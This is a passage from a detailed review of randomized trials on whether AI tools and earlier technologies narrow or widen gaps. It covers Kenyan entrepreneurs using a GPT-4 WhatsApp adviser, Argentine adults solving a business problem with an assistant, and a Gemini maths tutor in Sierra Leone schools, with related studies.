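| How people learned of it | Invitation from an interviewer | Radio advertisements |
| Share of people aware of it who wrote | About 5% | About 0.2% |
| Effect of making messages free | About 40% more people wrote | No measurable effect |
| Who wrote | More marginalized people than in other political activities | Richer, better educated and mostly male |

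The MPs received only 1,946 messages in six months, or about one a month for every 30,000 voters. Nearly half of the messages concerned personal matters. The service did not clearly increase people's belief that they could influence their MP, and Parliament eventually phased it out.

### Why the early promise faded

Poor publicity explains part of the failure. About a year after the campaign, the researchers played the advertisement to people and asked whether they had heard of uSpeak. In the participating constituencies, 24% said yes, compared with 17% elsewhere. Only 6% were confident that their own MP had taken part, and fewer than one in 200 knew the number to text.

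But people who did hear about the service rarely used it. If the advertisements had reached just a tenth of the 10 million voters, and 5% of those reached had written, as in the first trial, MPs would have received 50,000 messages. Something besides a lack of awareness must have kept people from writing.

The researchers tested whether people held back because they expected others to write for them. Some advertisements mentioned that other voters had been sending messages about education. These advertisements did not change how many people wrote, so the researchers found no support for this explanation.

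A personal invitation may have mattered more. In a further trial in Arua district, the researchers used a local text-message service with about 2,700 verified users. Before an opinion poll, some of them received three messages stressing that their answers mattered, which raised the response rate by 2 percentage points, from 9.4%. An interviewer who explains the service face to face probably has a stronger effect, but it would have to be far stronger to account for a response 25 times as high.

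The main reason seems to be that MPs did not respond. Only 9% of people who wrote said they had ever received an answer, and in 44 constituencies nobody had. Login records show that most MPs left many or all of their messages unread. About half of the people surveyed in the participating constituencies said they would not write because they did not expect their MP to respond, and about a quarter feared writing could get them into trouble.

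MPs who answered more also received more messages. Causation could run in either direction, since an MP with more messages has more reason to log in, but the pattern makes sense if voters had judged their MPs correctly. The 2011 trial could not reveal this problem because voters could send only one message, which the researchers passed on. Voters therefore never had to decide whether to write again after seeing whether anyone answered.

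The service increased people's capability by giving them a cheap way to send requests to MPs, but it didn't increase their power, because MPs had no new reason to grant those requests. The low price also had the opposite effect from the one the service's designers had hoped for. Any voter could write, but most of those who did already had more influence.

### Chatbots and the 2026 American midterms

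An AI chatbot removes one of the obstacles that kept the Beijing students from reading foreign news, because a voter can ask it a question without knowing which newspaper has the answer, though the voter still has to think of asking. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that 21% of US adults had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue before the November 2026 midterm elections.

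That figure measures use, not whether chatbots leave voters better or worse informed. The effect depends on how accurate the chatbots are and what people would have consulted otherwise. Someone who would have looked up nothing may benefit even from an imperfect source, but a voter who gets the wrong registration deadline may lose the chance to vote. Accurate answers can also mislead by omission, as the free newspapers in Dar es Salaam apparently did.

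## Kenya and Argentina: AI help for small businesses and less-schooled adults

AI help with work is easier to evaluate than AI help with voting because researchers can measure what people produce or earn with it. Two randomized trials gave adults free access to an AI assistant and compared its benefits for people who started out ahead and those who started out behind. In Kenya, an AI adviser widened the gap between stronger and weaker small businesses. In Argentina, an AI assistant closed three-quarters of the gap between adults with more and less schooling on a written business problem.

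### An AI adviser on WhatsApp

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports the Kenyan trial, which took place in 2023 among 640 owners of small businesses such as food stalls, poultry farms, clothes shops and internet cafés. The researchers recruited them through Facebook advertisements that did not mention AI. The median owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year. Profits averaged about 19,600 Kenyan shillings (roughly $120) a month.

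The researchers chose 322 of the owners at random and gave them free, unlimited use of an adviser built on GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March. Owners sent it questions on WhatsApp. It answered each with three to five suggestions, and owners could type a suggestion's number for more detail. The researchers had told the model to avoid expensive or high-tech ideas, so an owner who asked about raising money would read about family, friends or a *chama* (an informal savings group) rather than venture capital. The researchers also warned owners that the advice could be wrong and encouraged them to describe their businesses in detail.

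The other 318 owners received links to business guides from the International Labour Organization. The researchers expected the guides to have almost no effect, as in earlier studies. Only one owner later mentioned a guide when describing changes to the business. But because both groups received something, the owners with the adviser had less reason to exaggerate their profits to please the researchers.

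In the published appendix, Otis and colleagues report that 281 of the 322 owners sent the adviser at least one message, and that a typical user sent eight or nine. The appendix also shows that 36% of all the owners were already using ChatGPT at least once a week. This is hard to reconcile with the researchers' later article for managers, *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East), which says that 80% had never used any such tool. The adviser's effect did not clearly depend on the owner's gender or earlier use of ChatGPT.

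### Losses for weaker businesses

The owners reported their sales and profits four times over about two and a half months, and the researchers combined the figures into one index. On average, the adviser had no detectable effect on this index. In the 2024 draft, the estimated gain was 0.05 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.06 to 0.16.

The researchers had planned in advance to compare owners above and below the median for sales and profits before the trial. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, published in *Management Science*, reports that the adviser made the weaker half do nearly 10% worse, while the stronger half "may have benefited by over 15%". The two effects differed by more than 0.20 SD. Earlier drafts showed the same pattern with a somewhat larger difference. It was 0.27 SD in the 2024 draft, with a loss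 of about 8% for weaker owners and a gain of just over 15% for stronger ones, and nearly 0.25 SD in a later draft.

The loss among weaker owners is better established than the gain among stronger ones. The loss remains clearly significant after a correction for testing several outcomes. But the gain falls just short of significance at the 5% level, because a few very profitable businesses make the results for the stronger half noisy. The article for managers reports the 15% gain without this caveat.

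The result also depends partly on how the researchers measured performance. They had planned four versions of the index. The two that use amounts in shillings both show the split. The other two use a scale similar to a logarithm, which is closer to measuring percentage changes, and these gave the weakest results. Otis and colleagues prefer the shilling versions because reports of zero sales distort the other scale. This is a sound reason, but the result would be more convincing if it held in all four versions.

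### How owners chose among the suggestions

The researchers found little sign that the difference arose because stronger owners asked better questions. Stronger and weaker owners asked about similar topics, at similar length, and received similar advice. A computer model trained on the owners' messages could not tell the two groups apart any better than guessing. Both groups also acted on the advice, since words from the adviser's answers tended to turn up later in owners' descriptions of what they had changed, even when the owners had not used those words in their questions.

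Weaker and stronger owners made different changes. In the comparison group, 41% of weaker owners mentioned discounts or advertising, and the adviser raised this share by 12 percentage points. Stronger owners with the adviser showed no such increase. They used about 20% more unusual words, such as "detergent" and "headphones", which suggests changes specific to their businesses. One began renting out gaming accessories in an internet café, and another found a way to keep the power on during blackouts. Otis and colleagues conclude that the adviser gave everyone a mix of good and bad ideas and that stronger owners were better at picking the good ones.

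One published conversation shows why choosing is hard. A milk seller from the weaker half had raised prices after a supplier did, and was losing customers. The adviser's suggestions included explaining the increase, adding small gifts or loyalty points, and selling smaller quantities. The seller asked for more on flexible pricing and got another list, which included half-liter portions, bulk discounts, credit for trusted customers and buy-one-get-one-free offers. Half-liter portions might keep a customer who can no longer afford a full liter, without reducing the seller's margin, but giving away every second liter just after the wholesale price has gone up could mean selling at a loss. The adviser listed these ideas together and never asked what the seller paid for the milk. The seller later tried yogurt, another suggestion, and reported that it "didn't work".

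A fast-food stall owner from the stronger half was more skeptical. When the adviser suggested unusual dishes, the owner objected that low-income customers could not afford them. When it suggested collecting customers' opinions, the owner pointed out that many were bus passengers who might never return. The researchers chose both conversations as illustrations and do not say how either business fared.

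The figures on discounts also raise a problem for this explanation. Among stronger owners without the adviser, 55% mentioned discounts or advertising, and the adviser raised weaker owners only to about that rate. Discounts and advertising are unlikely to be mistakes in general if more successful businesses use them so often. They may have been mistakes for these particular businesses, which would fit the researchers' account, but weaker owners may also have lacked the money to do them well or to wait for the returns. An advertisement costs money at once and may bring in customers only months later, after the surveys had ended.

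"Weaker" means only that a business had low sales and profits before the trial. Its owner may have had poor judgment, or may have been a sensible person with a small stall and no savings. The researchers randomized access to the adviser, but not judgment or money, and they analyzed the owners' texts only after seeing the main result. They say they do not know whether better choices alone would have prevented the losses. Judgment is a plausible explanation, but the trial provides much less evidence for it than for the losses themselves.

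### A business problem in Argentina

For *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,174 Argentines aged 25 to 45 from survey panels in late 2025. The 520 people in the less-schooled group had finished high school but completed less than half of a degree or other course after it. The other 654, the more-schooled group, had completed more than half.

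Each participant read an email from an imaginary boss at a café, a food delivery service or an appliance store. The business had a problem, and a short report with text, a table and a graph contained everything needed to diagnose it. Participants had to write a reply that answered three questions about the cause and proposed a solution. The researchers randomly chose who could use an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which already had the report loaded. The session took about 21 minutes.

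Participants could earn up to 25,000 pesos (about $18) in supermarket gift cards, about 15 hours' pay at the minimum wage. They were ranked only against others with similar schooling and the same access to AI. The top third in each group got the full amount, the middle third got half, and the rest got nothing. Everyone therefore had a reason to try, including people who expected to do worse than university graduates.

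Content counted for two-thirds of each reply's score and writing for one-third. The grader was an AI model, GPT-5-mini, which might favor text written by another AI. To check for this, two economics students graded a tenth of the replies without knowing who had used the assistant, and their scores closely matched the model's.

| | Less schooling | More schooling | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score without AI (SD) | 0 | 0.548 | 0.548 |
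| Effect of offering AI (SD) | 1.242 | 0.834 | |
| Score with AI (SD) | 1.242 | 1.382 | 0.139 |

The scores are relative to the less-schooled participants who worked without AI. Being offered the assistant raised scores a great deal in both groups, but it helped the less-schooled group more and closed about 75% of the gap. Less-schooled people with AI did much better than more-schooled people without it. If scores followed a bell curve, a gain of 1.24 SD would lift someone from the middle of the less-schooled group to about the 89th percentile. These gains may understate the effect of using AI, because 16% of the people offered the assistant did not use it, and the researchers suspect that 13% of the comparison group secretly used their own AI.

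The gap shrank in both content and writing, so better spelling alone does not explain the narrowing. The ten-point limit may have contributed a little by hiding further improvement among top scorers. About 21% of the more-schooled participants with AI scored at or near the maximum, compared with 13% of the less-schooled.

Participants' conversations with the assistant may help explain why a small gap remained. Participants in both groups sent about three messages each and asked for help with about the same share of the task. More-schooled participants gave somewhat more detailed instructions and were more likely to combine the AI's text with their own. Less-schooled participants were 10 percentage points more likely to paste in its text whole. These are associations, and more-schooled participants were also somewhat more likely to have used AI before.

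### Answering without the assistant

Right after the task, everyone answered a few more questions without AI. They had to explain the root cause of the problem to the boss, interpret the graph and recall a fact from the report. Among less-schooled participants, those who had used the assistant scored 0.17 SD higher than those who had not. Among more-schooled participants, the difference was 0.07 SD, which could be due to chance. The gap between less-schooled and more-schooled participants was 0.30 SD without earlier access to AI and 0.20 SD with it, but this apparent narrowing could also be due to chance.

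Among people who relied heavily on the assistant, those who spent longer on the main task scored about the same on it as those who finished quickly, but about two-thirds of a standard deviation higher on the questions afterward. A quick user could submit a good answer without absorbing much of it. However, more motivated or able people may have chosen to spend longer, so making everyone slow down might not have the same effect.

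The follow-up is the fairer comparison with the computer programs in Peru, Romania and California, because pupils there took their exams without the computers and were tested on what they had learned. The main score in Argentina measures what people could do while using AI. That is a real gain in capability, but it lasts only as long as they have access. Even the 0.17 SD in the follow-up is not evidence of lasting skill, because people answered those questions minutes later and about the same problem. To test for lasting skill, researchers would need to give people a new problem, without AI, some weeks later.

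### One task or a whole business

The two trials divided people differently, so they do not directly contradict each other. In Argentina, Cruces and colleagues compared people by schooling, while in Kenya, Otis and colleagues compared businesses by earlier sales and profits. Only 10% of the Kenyan owners had never attended college, so the Kenyan trial does not show that AI harms people with little education. Nor does the Argentine trial show that AI helps struggling businesses.

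The kind of work probably explains more. In Argentina, someone else had already picked the problem, collected the relevant facts and given them to the AI. The Kenyan owners had to decide what to ask, and the AI adviser received only what they typed, an average of about 14 words per question. That is too little to describe a shop's costs, customers and competitors, so much of the advice was bound to be generic. Owners then had to work out which parts applied to them.

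The Argentine study graded proposed solutions, while the Kenyan study measured profits. The Argentine graders gave points for a solution that was concrete, realistic and aimed at the root cause, but nobody had to carry it out in a real café. A suggestion to offer discounts could earn a good mark from them and still lose money for a business in Nairobi. *Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI* (2026), a small trial, also found that AI can improve graded business work. The 36 entrepreneurship students who practiced with AI averaged 67.6% on a business plan, compared with 60.5% for the 16 who did not. With so few students, the size of the gain is uncertain, and a better plan need not lead to a more profitable business. Profits are also much noisier than grades, so a small average benefit in Kenya would be hard to detect, but noise would not by itself produce a loss among weaker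 owners.

The Argentine trial provides the closest evidence on judgment. Of the people who used the assistant, 64% submitted a reply that included its full text, and heavy users who finished quickly did as well as those who took longer. The task was to produce text, so the AI could supply most of what a less-schooled person lacked. It could not do that for the milk seller, who still had to choose a plan, find a supplier and persuade customers to buy.

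The Kenyan adviser also used an older model, but its age alone is unlikely to explain the losses, because weaker workers gained most in several workplace studies from the same period, which Cruces and colleagues summarize. In a 2023 experiment by Noy and Zhang, 444 professionals wrote better and faster with ChatGPT, and those who wrote worst without it improved most. Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied 5,172 customer-support agents and found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15% on average and by 30 to 34% for novices and less skilled agents, with little effect on the most experienced. Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that AI improved the work of weaker management consultants by about 43% and that of stronger ones by 17%. Most of this work had clear limits, like the Argentine task, and the AI could draft much of it.

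Later findings are more mixed. Three field experiments with 4,867 software developers found that AI helped the less experienced most, but Daniotti and colleagues (2026) later found, in data on more than 160,000 developers, that experienced developers got most of the gains and beginners benefited little. The later study did not randomize access, so developers who took up AI may have differed in other ways. Roldan's 2024 study of a university debating competition found that AI helped stronger debaters more. Debaters must choose which arguments to use against a live opponent, so this result looks more like Kenya's than Argentina's.

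These studies suggest that AI narrows gaps when it can do the part of the job that weaker workers do badly, and can widen them when people must judge and carry out its suggestions themselves. Toyama's amplification thesis would predict roughly this for open-ended work, but it fits the Argentine result less well. No trial has yet tested the explanation directly by giving the same people the same AI for both kinds of work.

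A narrower gap in output also may not lead to a narrower gap in pay. If less-schooled adults can write nearly as good a business analysis as graduates, employers might hire them for better jobs. But they might also pay less for such analyses once almost anyone with an AI can write one. Cruces and colleagues measured neither hiring nor wages.

### Newer studies of entrepreneurs

Current models are far better than GPT-4 and might give a shopkeeper better advice or help more with carrying it out. David Holtz, who worked on the Kenyan trial, told Columbia Business School that people need expertise to get the most from AI, but that the adviser is "just a few tweaks away" from something that would probably help the great majority of people. He mentioned some evidence that human coaches can help owners use the advice, and estimated that the AI itself cost a few dollars per participant.

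The strongest recent evidence comes from startups with far more resources than a Kenyan food stall. In *Mapping AI into Production* (2026), Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning, who also worked on the Kenyan trial, studied 515 startups that they describe as high-growth. All received access to leading AI models, credits to pay for using them and technical training, according to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?* from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard. A randomly chosen group also saw case studies of how other companies had reorganized their work around AI, while the rest attended workshops on general business practice.

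The companies that saw the case studies found 44% more uses for AI, completed 12% more tasks and were 18% more likely to win paying customers. Their revenue was 1.9 times that of the comparison group. Since both groups had the same tools, access cannot explain the difference. Knowing where to use AI evidently helped a lot, and examples could teach it, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to make a giveaway more useful. But the largest gains in revenue came at or above the 90th percentile, so the case studies mainly made the top of the group more successful. The trial included only startups of this kind, so it provides little evidence about ordinary small businesses like those in Kenya.

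Evidence from China also suggests that local knowledge matters. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2026) compares small areas before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The number of new small firms increased most where more people already had AI-related skills. AI may have made it easier for these people to start a business, but the skills were not randomly distributed, so these areas might have grown faster for other reasons.

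Reports from programs without a comparison group are harder to interpret. Educate!'s *Scaling Business Coaching and Support to Young People Across Rural Kenya* describes an AI coach that refers difficult cases to human advisers, which is roughly the combination Holtz has in mind. The organization reports that incomes among young people who received coaching and support on the platform were 62% higher after its training camp than before. Some of that rise might have happened anyway. In the trial by Otis and colleagues, average monthly profits in the comparison group, which did not have the AI adviser, rose by 28% over a few months.

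Comparison groups are also becoming harder to keep away from AI. In the United States, at least four million people used ChatGPT in March 2026 to plan, start or run a business, according to OpenAI's *AI is becoming a first hire for small businesses* (2026). A trial there would mostly measure how much more a particular AI adviser helps than the chatbots owners already use. Where fewer people use AI, researchers can still test the effect of access itself. In Uganda, a team led by Stephen Anderson is giving half of 332 business owners in and around Kampala a custom AI mentor for a year and measuring their sales and profits, according to the trial's registration, *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (2026).

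A trial in Tanzania could help separate the value of AI from the value of instruction. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Leveraging Voice-Based Digital Learning and Generative AI to Enhance Financial Literacy* describes how researchers randomly assigned 1,200 business owners to recorded lessons on credit, a voice chatbot, both or neither. The chatbot speaks Kiswahili and works on a basic phone, so it can reach owners who have no smartphone or cannot easily read. If the lessons help owners judge the chatbot's advice, those who receive both should gain more than the sum of the two separate effects. The researchers expect results in 2027, but they plan to measure financial knowledge, borrowing and attitudes to business, not profits.

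## Sierra Leone: an AI tutor in mathematics lessons

The adults in Kenya and Argentina used AI to get work done, but schools want pupils to know more even after the AI is switched off. A pupil who solves an equation with a chatbot's help shows assisted performance. Retaining the skill means being able to solve a similar equation alone some weeks later.

In late 2025, the AI laboratory Google DeepMind and the educational technology organization Fab AI tested an AI tutor in Sierra Leone. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports that classes using the tutor in mathematics lessons scored 0.258 standard deviations higher on an end-of-term paper test than classes with ordinary lessons. Pupils who were already good at mathematics gained the most.

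### How the lessons worked

The trial covered 1,763 pupils aged 13 or older in 48 classes at 12 government-supported junior secondary schools, all in one district. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly assigned classes to the tutor or to ordinary lessons, with 24 classes in each group overall. All the teachers had already taken the same one-day training, so training alone cannot explain a difference between the groups.

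Many teachers taught both AI-tutor classes and comparison classes, and some planned their topics with colleagues who taught the other kind. One teacher of a comparison class also organized extra lessons outside the normal timetable. If these things affected the results, they probably made the measured difference smaller.

The tutor was Guided Learning, a mode of Google's Gemini chatbot tuned to lead pupils through a problem instead of solving it for them. The researchers set up the pupils' accounts so that Gemini worked only in this mode. About 76% of its messages asked a question meant to help the pupil take the next step, and only 2% gave a solution. Conversations in which pupils mainly wanted an answer made up 25% of the messages in the first week, but 5% over the whole trial. Another Gemini model did this sorting. Pupils often began with a prompt their teacher had written, so the figures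 partly reflect the teachers' preparation.

Each Gemini lesson was supposed to have four steps. The teacher would introduce the topic and check what pupils already knew. Pupils would then work with Gemini in pairs on a shared tablet or computer, one typing while the other took notes. Next, the class would discuss what they had learned, and finally the teacher would sum up. Teachers also had to set the lesson's aims beforehand and write questions on the board to help pupils talk to Gemini.

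While the pairs worked, teachers walked around and helped pupils who were stuck. One teacher said pupils called out "from all angles". In focus groups after the trial, eleven teachers said poor reading or writing held pupils back, and nine mentioned problems with the internet or electricity. Each school had a monitor who charged the devices and dealt with technical faults.

The researchers asked teachers to use Gemini in two of the four mathematics periods each week, a total of 12 hours over eight weeks. Classes averaged about 15 hours, and 69% of pupils attended at least 12. Google DeepMind's announcement of the results, *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026), contrasts that 69% with the 5% typical of voluntary educational technology. But these pupils had not volunteered, and their hours come from attendance records for timetabled lessons,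 so the 69% reflects the timetable more than how much pupils wanted to use Gemini. In rural Peru, where teachers decided whether to use the free laptops, the program added only about 15 minutes of computer time a week to mathematics lessons.

Some classes logged more than 24 hours, as much time as all their mathematics periods over eight weeks. These classes must have given up nearly all their ordinary lessons or spent extra time on mathematics. Extra time could have raised their scores however the pupils used it.

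### How firm the average gain is

Oxford MeasurEd, a research consultancy, wrote the multiple-choice tests and calculated the scores without knowing which classes had used Gemini. The gain of 0.258 standard deviations would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.027 to 0.488, so the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly half a standard deviation.

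This estimate covers the 1,423 pupils who took both the first and last tests, and it adjusts for their starting scores. The adjustment is sensible because, by chance, the Gemini classes had somewhat weaker pupils. But the trial's analysis plan, Fab AI's *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning*, specified two estimates that would together be the main result. The second, a simpler comparison of all 1,637 pupils who took the final test, gave a gain of 0.216 SD. That gain is not statistically significant, and it appears only in the technical report's appendix. The two estimates are close enough not to conflict, but together they are weaker evidence than the headline figure alone.

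The trial was also barely large enough. Fab AI calculated in advance that the trial could reliably detect effects of about 0.257 SD or more. In a trial this size, a result is more likely to reach statistical significance if chance has pushed it upward, so a repeat might well find a smaller gain.

Google and Fab AI also estimate that completing 12 hours with Gemini raised scores by 0.38 SD. This estimate assumes that pupils who completed fewer than 12 hours gained nothing. Their other estimate, 0.016 SD per hour, implies a gain of only 0.19 SD from 12 hours. Neither estimate shows that more hours would produce more learning, because the researchers did not vary the number of hours at random.

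### Stronger pupils gained most

The table shows the final scores that Google and Fab AI's estimates imply for pupils at three starting levels, relative to an average pupil in ordinary lessons.

| Starting level in mathematics | Final score, ordinary lessons (SD) | Final score, Gemini lessons (SD) | Effect of Gemini lessons (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 SD below average | -0.187 | -0.132 | 0.055 |
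| Average | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 1 SD above average | 0.187 | 0.632 | 0.445 |

Lessons with Gemini raised scores on average, but a pupil who started well above average gained about eight times as much from them as one who started well below. These two pupils would finish the term 0.76 SD apart with Gemini, compared with 0.37 SD apart in ordinary lessons.

The researchers' plan did not list starting level in mathematics among the differences they would examine, which is a reason for some caution. However, the pattern is statistically much stronger than the average gain, and Google had little motive to look for it. Ghahramani acknowledges the problem and says the tools should give the most help to the pupils who need it most.

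The plan did include a comparison between grades. Eighth graders gained about 0.35 SD, while seventh graders scored 0.08 SD lower with Gemini than without it. Only 16 of the classes were in seventh grade, so the small loss may not be real, but the whole average gain came from eighth grade. This result, too, appears only in the appendix. If eighth graders knew more mathematics at the start, the differences by grade and by starting level may partly be the same pattern.

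A tutor that answers a question with another question is most useful to pupils who can work out the reply. One teacher said that some pupils did not know their multiplication tables, and a hint that assumes this knowledge would not help them much. This explanation fits Toyama's amplification thesis, but the trial cannot confirm it because pupils shared devices, so the researchers could not match conversations to individual test scores. Nine teachers also described pairing strong pupils with weak ones, and the stronger partner may have done most of the thinking.

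Pupils who started with better English reading scores did not gain measurably more, although the teachers' comments suggest that reading ability mattered. One teacher said that only a few pupils could read well, so there may have been too few good readers for a difference to show.

### A short trial run by the developer

The trial did not measure whether the gains lasted. Data collection ended on December 10, five days after the last lessons, according to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of economics experiments. Pupils were excited about the tablets, and teachers described them rushing to class, but this enthusiasm might fade over a full school year.

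Half of the test questions covered that term's topics, and the rest covered broader or earlier material. Tests this closely tied to lessons usually show larger effects than general examinations. This is less of a concern here than in some trials because the comparison classes followed the same curriculum. But Google and Fab AI do not report results for the two halves separately, so we cannot tell whether pupils improved on anything beyond that term's topics.

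Google was testing its own product and led the writing of the technical report, but some safeguards limited its influence. Fab AI led the evaluation, an outside firm produced the scores, and the researchers registered the trial in advance. In their plan, they also promised to publish the code for the main analysis. But the registry entry lists no program files and marks the data as unavailable even on request, so outsiders cannot check the analysis.

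### Why "years of learning" mislead

Ghahramani describes the gain, achieved in eight weeks, as "roughly 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical learning progress". *Equivalent Years of Schooling* (Evans and Yuan, 2019) estimates that a year of school in low- and middle-income countries raises scores by 0.15 to 0.21 SD. Dividing the 0.258 SD gain by these figures gives 1.7 and 1.2 years.

Evans and Yuan based the two figures on reading tests taken by people aged 15 to 64 in the cities of Bolivia, Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and Vietnam, comparing those with more schooling to those with less. The figures therefore cover neither mathematics nor Sierra Leone. Adults with one to twelve years of schooling also probably differ more in reading than pupils in two neighboring grades differ in mathematics. If so, one standard deviation represents more learning among the adults than among the pupils, and the conversion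 overstates the number of years.

The answer also depends heavily on the choice of country. The same 0.258 SD equals 2.4 years with one of Evans and Yuan's estimates for Colombia, but less than one year with their figure for Texas, where pupils gain about 0.3 SD in reading each year. In the Sierra Leone comparison classes, scores rose by only 0.007 SD over the term, and at that rate a gain of 0.258 SD would take about 37 terms. This result is absurd even though the calculation uses the right pupils, subject and test, because it divides by a number that is tiny and very uncertain.

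The RAND Corporation's *Research Rigor Is Undermined by Translating Into Years of Learning* (2019) describes the same problem in American data, where a reading effect of -0.20 SD converted to 37 years of learning under one method and 276 under another. RAND's researchers compared four ways of explaining effects to the public and found that years of learning worked worst and percentiles best. In percentiles, the gain in Sierra Leone is a move from the 50th to the 60th, which is worthwhile but sounds much less dramatic than the same gain in years of learning.

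*How Big Are Effect Sizes in International Education Studies?* (Evans and Yuan, 2022) reports a typical effect on mathematics of 0.07 SD in randomized trials in low- and middle-income countries. This trial's gain of 0.258 SD would rank between the 80th and 90th percentiles. However, smaller trials tend to report larger effects. Among trials with about as many pupils as this one, the same gain would rank between the 60th and 70th percentiles for reading and mathematics together. Multiple-choice tests also tend to show effects about twice as large as tests with open-ended questions.

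Even an effect measured in standard deviations can be a poor guide to how much pupils learned. The Center for Global Development compares two reading programs. One in Nigeria had an effect of 0.42 standard deviations, but the children could read only a third of a word more per minute, while one in Colombia had an effect of 0.17 and the children could read five more words per minute. Google and Fab AI could make their result clearer by publishing some of the questions and the share of each group that answered them correctly.

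### When the chatbot will do the work

Every pupil who used Gemini in the Sierra Leone trial had the same mode, so the trial did not test whether it matters that the tutor asks questions. Bastani and colleagues did compare two versions of an AI tutor, in a trial where Turkish high school pupils practiced mathematics with GPT-4. Pupils with an unrestricted version did better during practice than pupils without AI, but worse on a later test that everyone took unaided. The other version gave hints designed by teachers and withheld the answers. Pupils who used it scored 0.18 SD higher on the later test than pupils with the unrestricted version, according to Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*.

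Ordinary chatbots do not always reduce learning. In their own trial, Contractor and Reyes gave 211 students at Middlebury, a selective American college, up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar technology and write an essay on it. They randomly chose which students could use ChatGPT or other AI tools. Everyone then took a test without AI. Students who had been allowed to use AI scored 0.28 SD higher right away and 0.21 SD higher a week later, though the later gain is significant only at the 10% level. Rule-breaking by some students on the first test may account for about a fifth of the immediate gain, but nobody broke the rules on the second test.

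The essays show how much students' performance with AI can differ from the skill they retain. Seven students mostly had ChatGPT write their essays, which graders rated 1.5 SD above the comparison group's. A week later, when everyone wrote a second essay without AI, these students scored 0.14 SD below the comparison group. The 46 students who used AI mainly for explanations had hardly improved their first essays, but they did somewhat better than the comparison group on the second. Because seven students are very few and they chose how to use the tool, this is more an illustration than a measurement.

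Experiments that randomly steer people toward different ways of using the same AI provide better evidence. Contractor and Reyes found six, including the Turkish one. In four of them, encouraging learners to do more of the work themselves raised their later unaided scores by between 0.13 and 0.78 SD. In another, a tutor-like chatbot taught students no more than ChatGPT did, and in the last, written advice led students to paste in questions less often but did not improve their exam results. Withholding answers therefore seems to help in most cases, but not all.

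Contractor and Reyes calculate an average gain of 0.19 SD (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29) across 14 other randomized studies in which students took the tests without AI. This is good evidence that AI can help students learn, but a poor guide to what a free chatbot would do in a particular school, because the studies tested very different tools, many of them specially adapted for teaching. People may also overestimate how much AI helps. The Middlebury students who had not been allowed to use AI guessed that it would have raised their later test scores by 25.5 percentage points, but the measured effect was 3.9 points.

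The time students spend on the work also matters. The Middlebury students gained little by finishing early, because each session lasted at least 50 minutes, and those with AI spent about as long learning as those without it. At home, a student can use AI to finish sooner and do something more enjoyable. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of Chinese secondary pupils by Strömberg and colleagues, in which the pupils who finished their homework fastest with AI accounted for most of the loss in exam scores. Pupils who used AI but took as long as those without it did just as well in the exam. Similarly, in Argentina, people who relied heavily on the assistant but worked slowly remembered more afterward.

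Contractor and Reyes provide some further evidence that AI helps stronger students more. In a July 2026 version of their paper, they reported that gains tended to be larger among students with higher grades and admissions test scores. With only 211 students, they could not measure such differences precisely.

OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes a trial of a similar tutoring tool, ChatGPT's study mode, with more than 300 college students. Those offered it scored about 15% higher on a microeconomics exam than students who used Google Search and YouTube, but there was no measurable difference in neuroscience. Technical problems reduced the time some students spent studying with the tool. OpenAI acknowledges that such short trials cannot show whether gains last, and it is now helping to follow students over several months in Estonia's school program.

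### Tool, teacher and timetable

Unlike the other classes, the Gemini classes in Sierra Leone had an AI tutor, tablets or computers, work in pairs, a planned lesson format and a monitor who kept the equipment running. The trial measured the combined effect of these differences, not the effect of each one. Google and Fab AI say the teachers' work was as essential as Gemini.

Better-planned lessons can raise scores without AI. Evans and Yuan found a median gain of 0.13 SD in reading from programs that gave teachers new lesson content and training. That is half the gain in Sierra Leone, but the two results are only roughly comparable because the subjects differ and the comparison teachers in Sierra Leone also received the training.

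A World Bank trial in Nigeria is even harder to interpret. Potkalitsky's *What Are We Buying When We Buy an AI Tutor?* describes how first-year senior secondary students at nine public schools used Microsoft's Copilot, which ran on GPT-4, in supervised English sessions for six weeks. They gained 0.23 standard deviations in English, but the sessions took place after school, so they also got more hours of English. In Sierra Leone, Gemini mostly replaced ordinary mathematics lessons, so extra time is a less likely explanation there.

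A trial at Bocconi University in Italy shows how researchers can measure the effect of a tool separately from the effect of the teaching around it. OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 first-year students wrote marketing recommendations for the university's shop. The researchers randomly gave some classes ChatGPT, some a short exercise in reasoning about cause and effect, some both and some neither. ChatGPT raised grades by almost one point on a five-point scale. The exercise did not raise grades, but it led students to propose a wider range of ideas and explain better why they might work. Students who had both got both benefits. However, the graders marked work that students had done with ChatGPT available, and OpenAI reports no later test without it, so the trial does not show what skills students retained.

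| Trial | What differed between the groups | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | Gemini lessons or ordinary lessons | Combined effect of AI, devices and lesson format on learning |
| Nigeria | Supervised Copilot sessions after school or none | Combined effect of AI, supervision and extra hours |
| Turkey | Unrestricted GPT-4, a version with hints, or no AI | Whether withholding answers protects learning |
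| Middlebury | AI allowed or forbidden, in equal time | Effect of an ordinary chatbot on learning |
| Bocconi | ChatGPT, reasoning exercise, both or neither | Separate effects of tool and training on assisted work |

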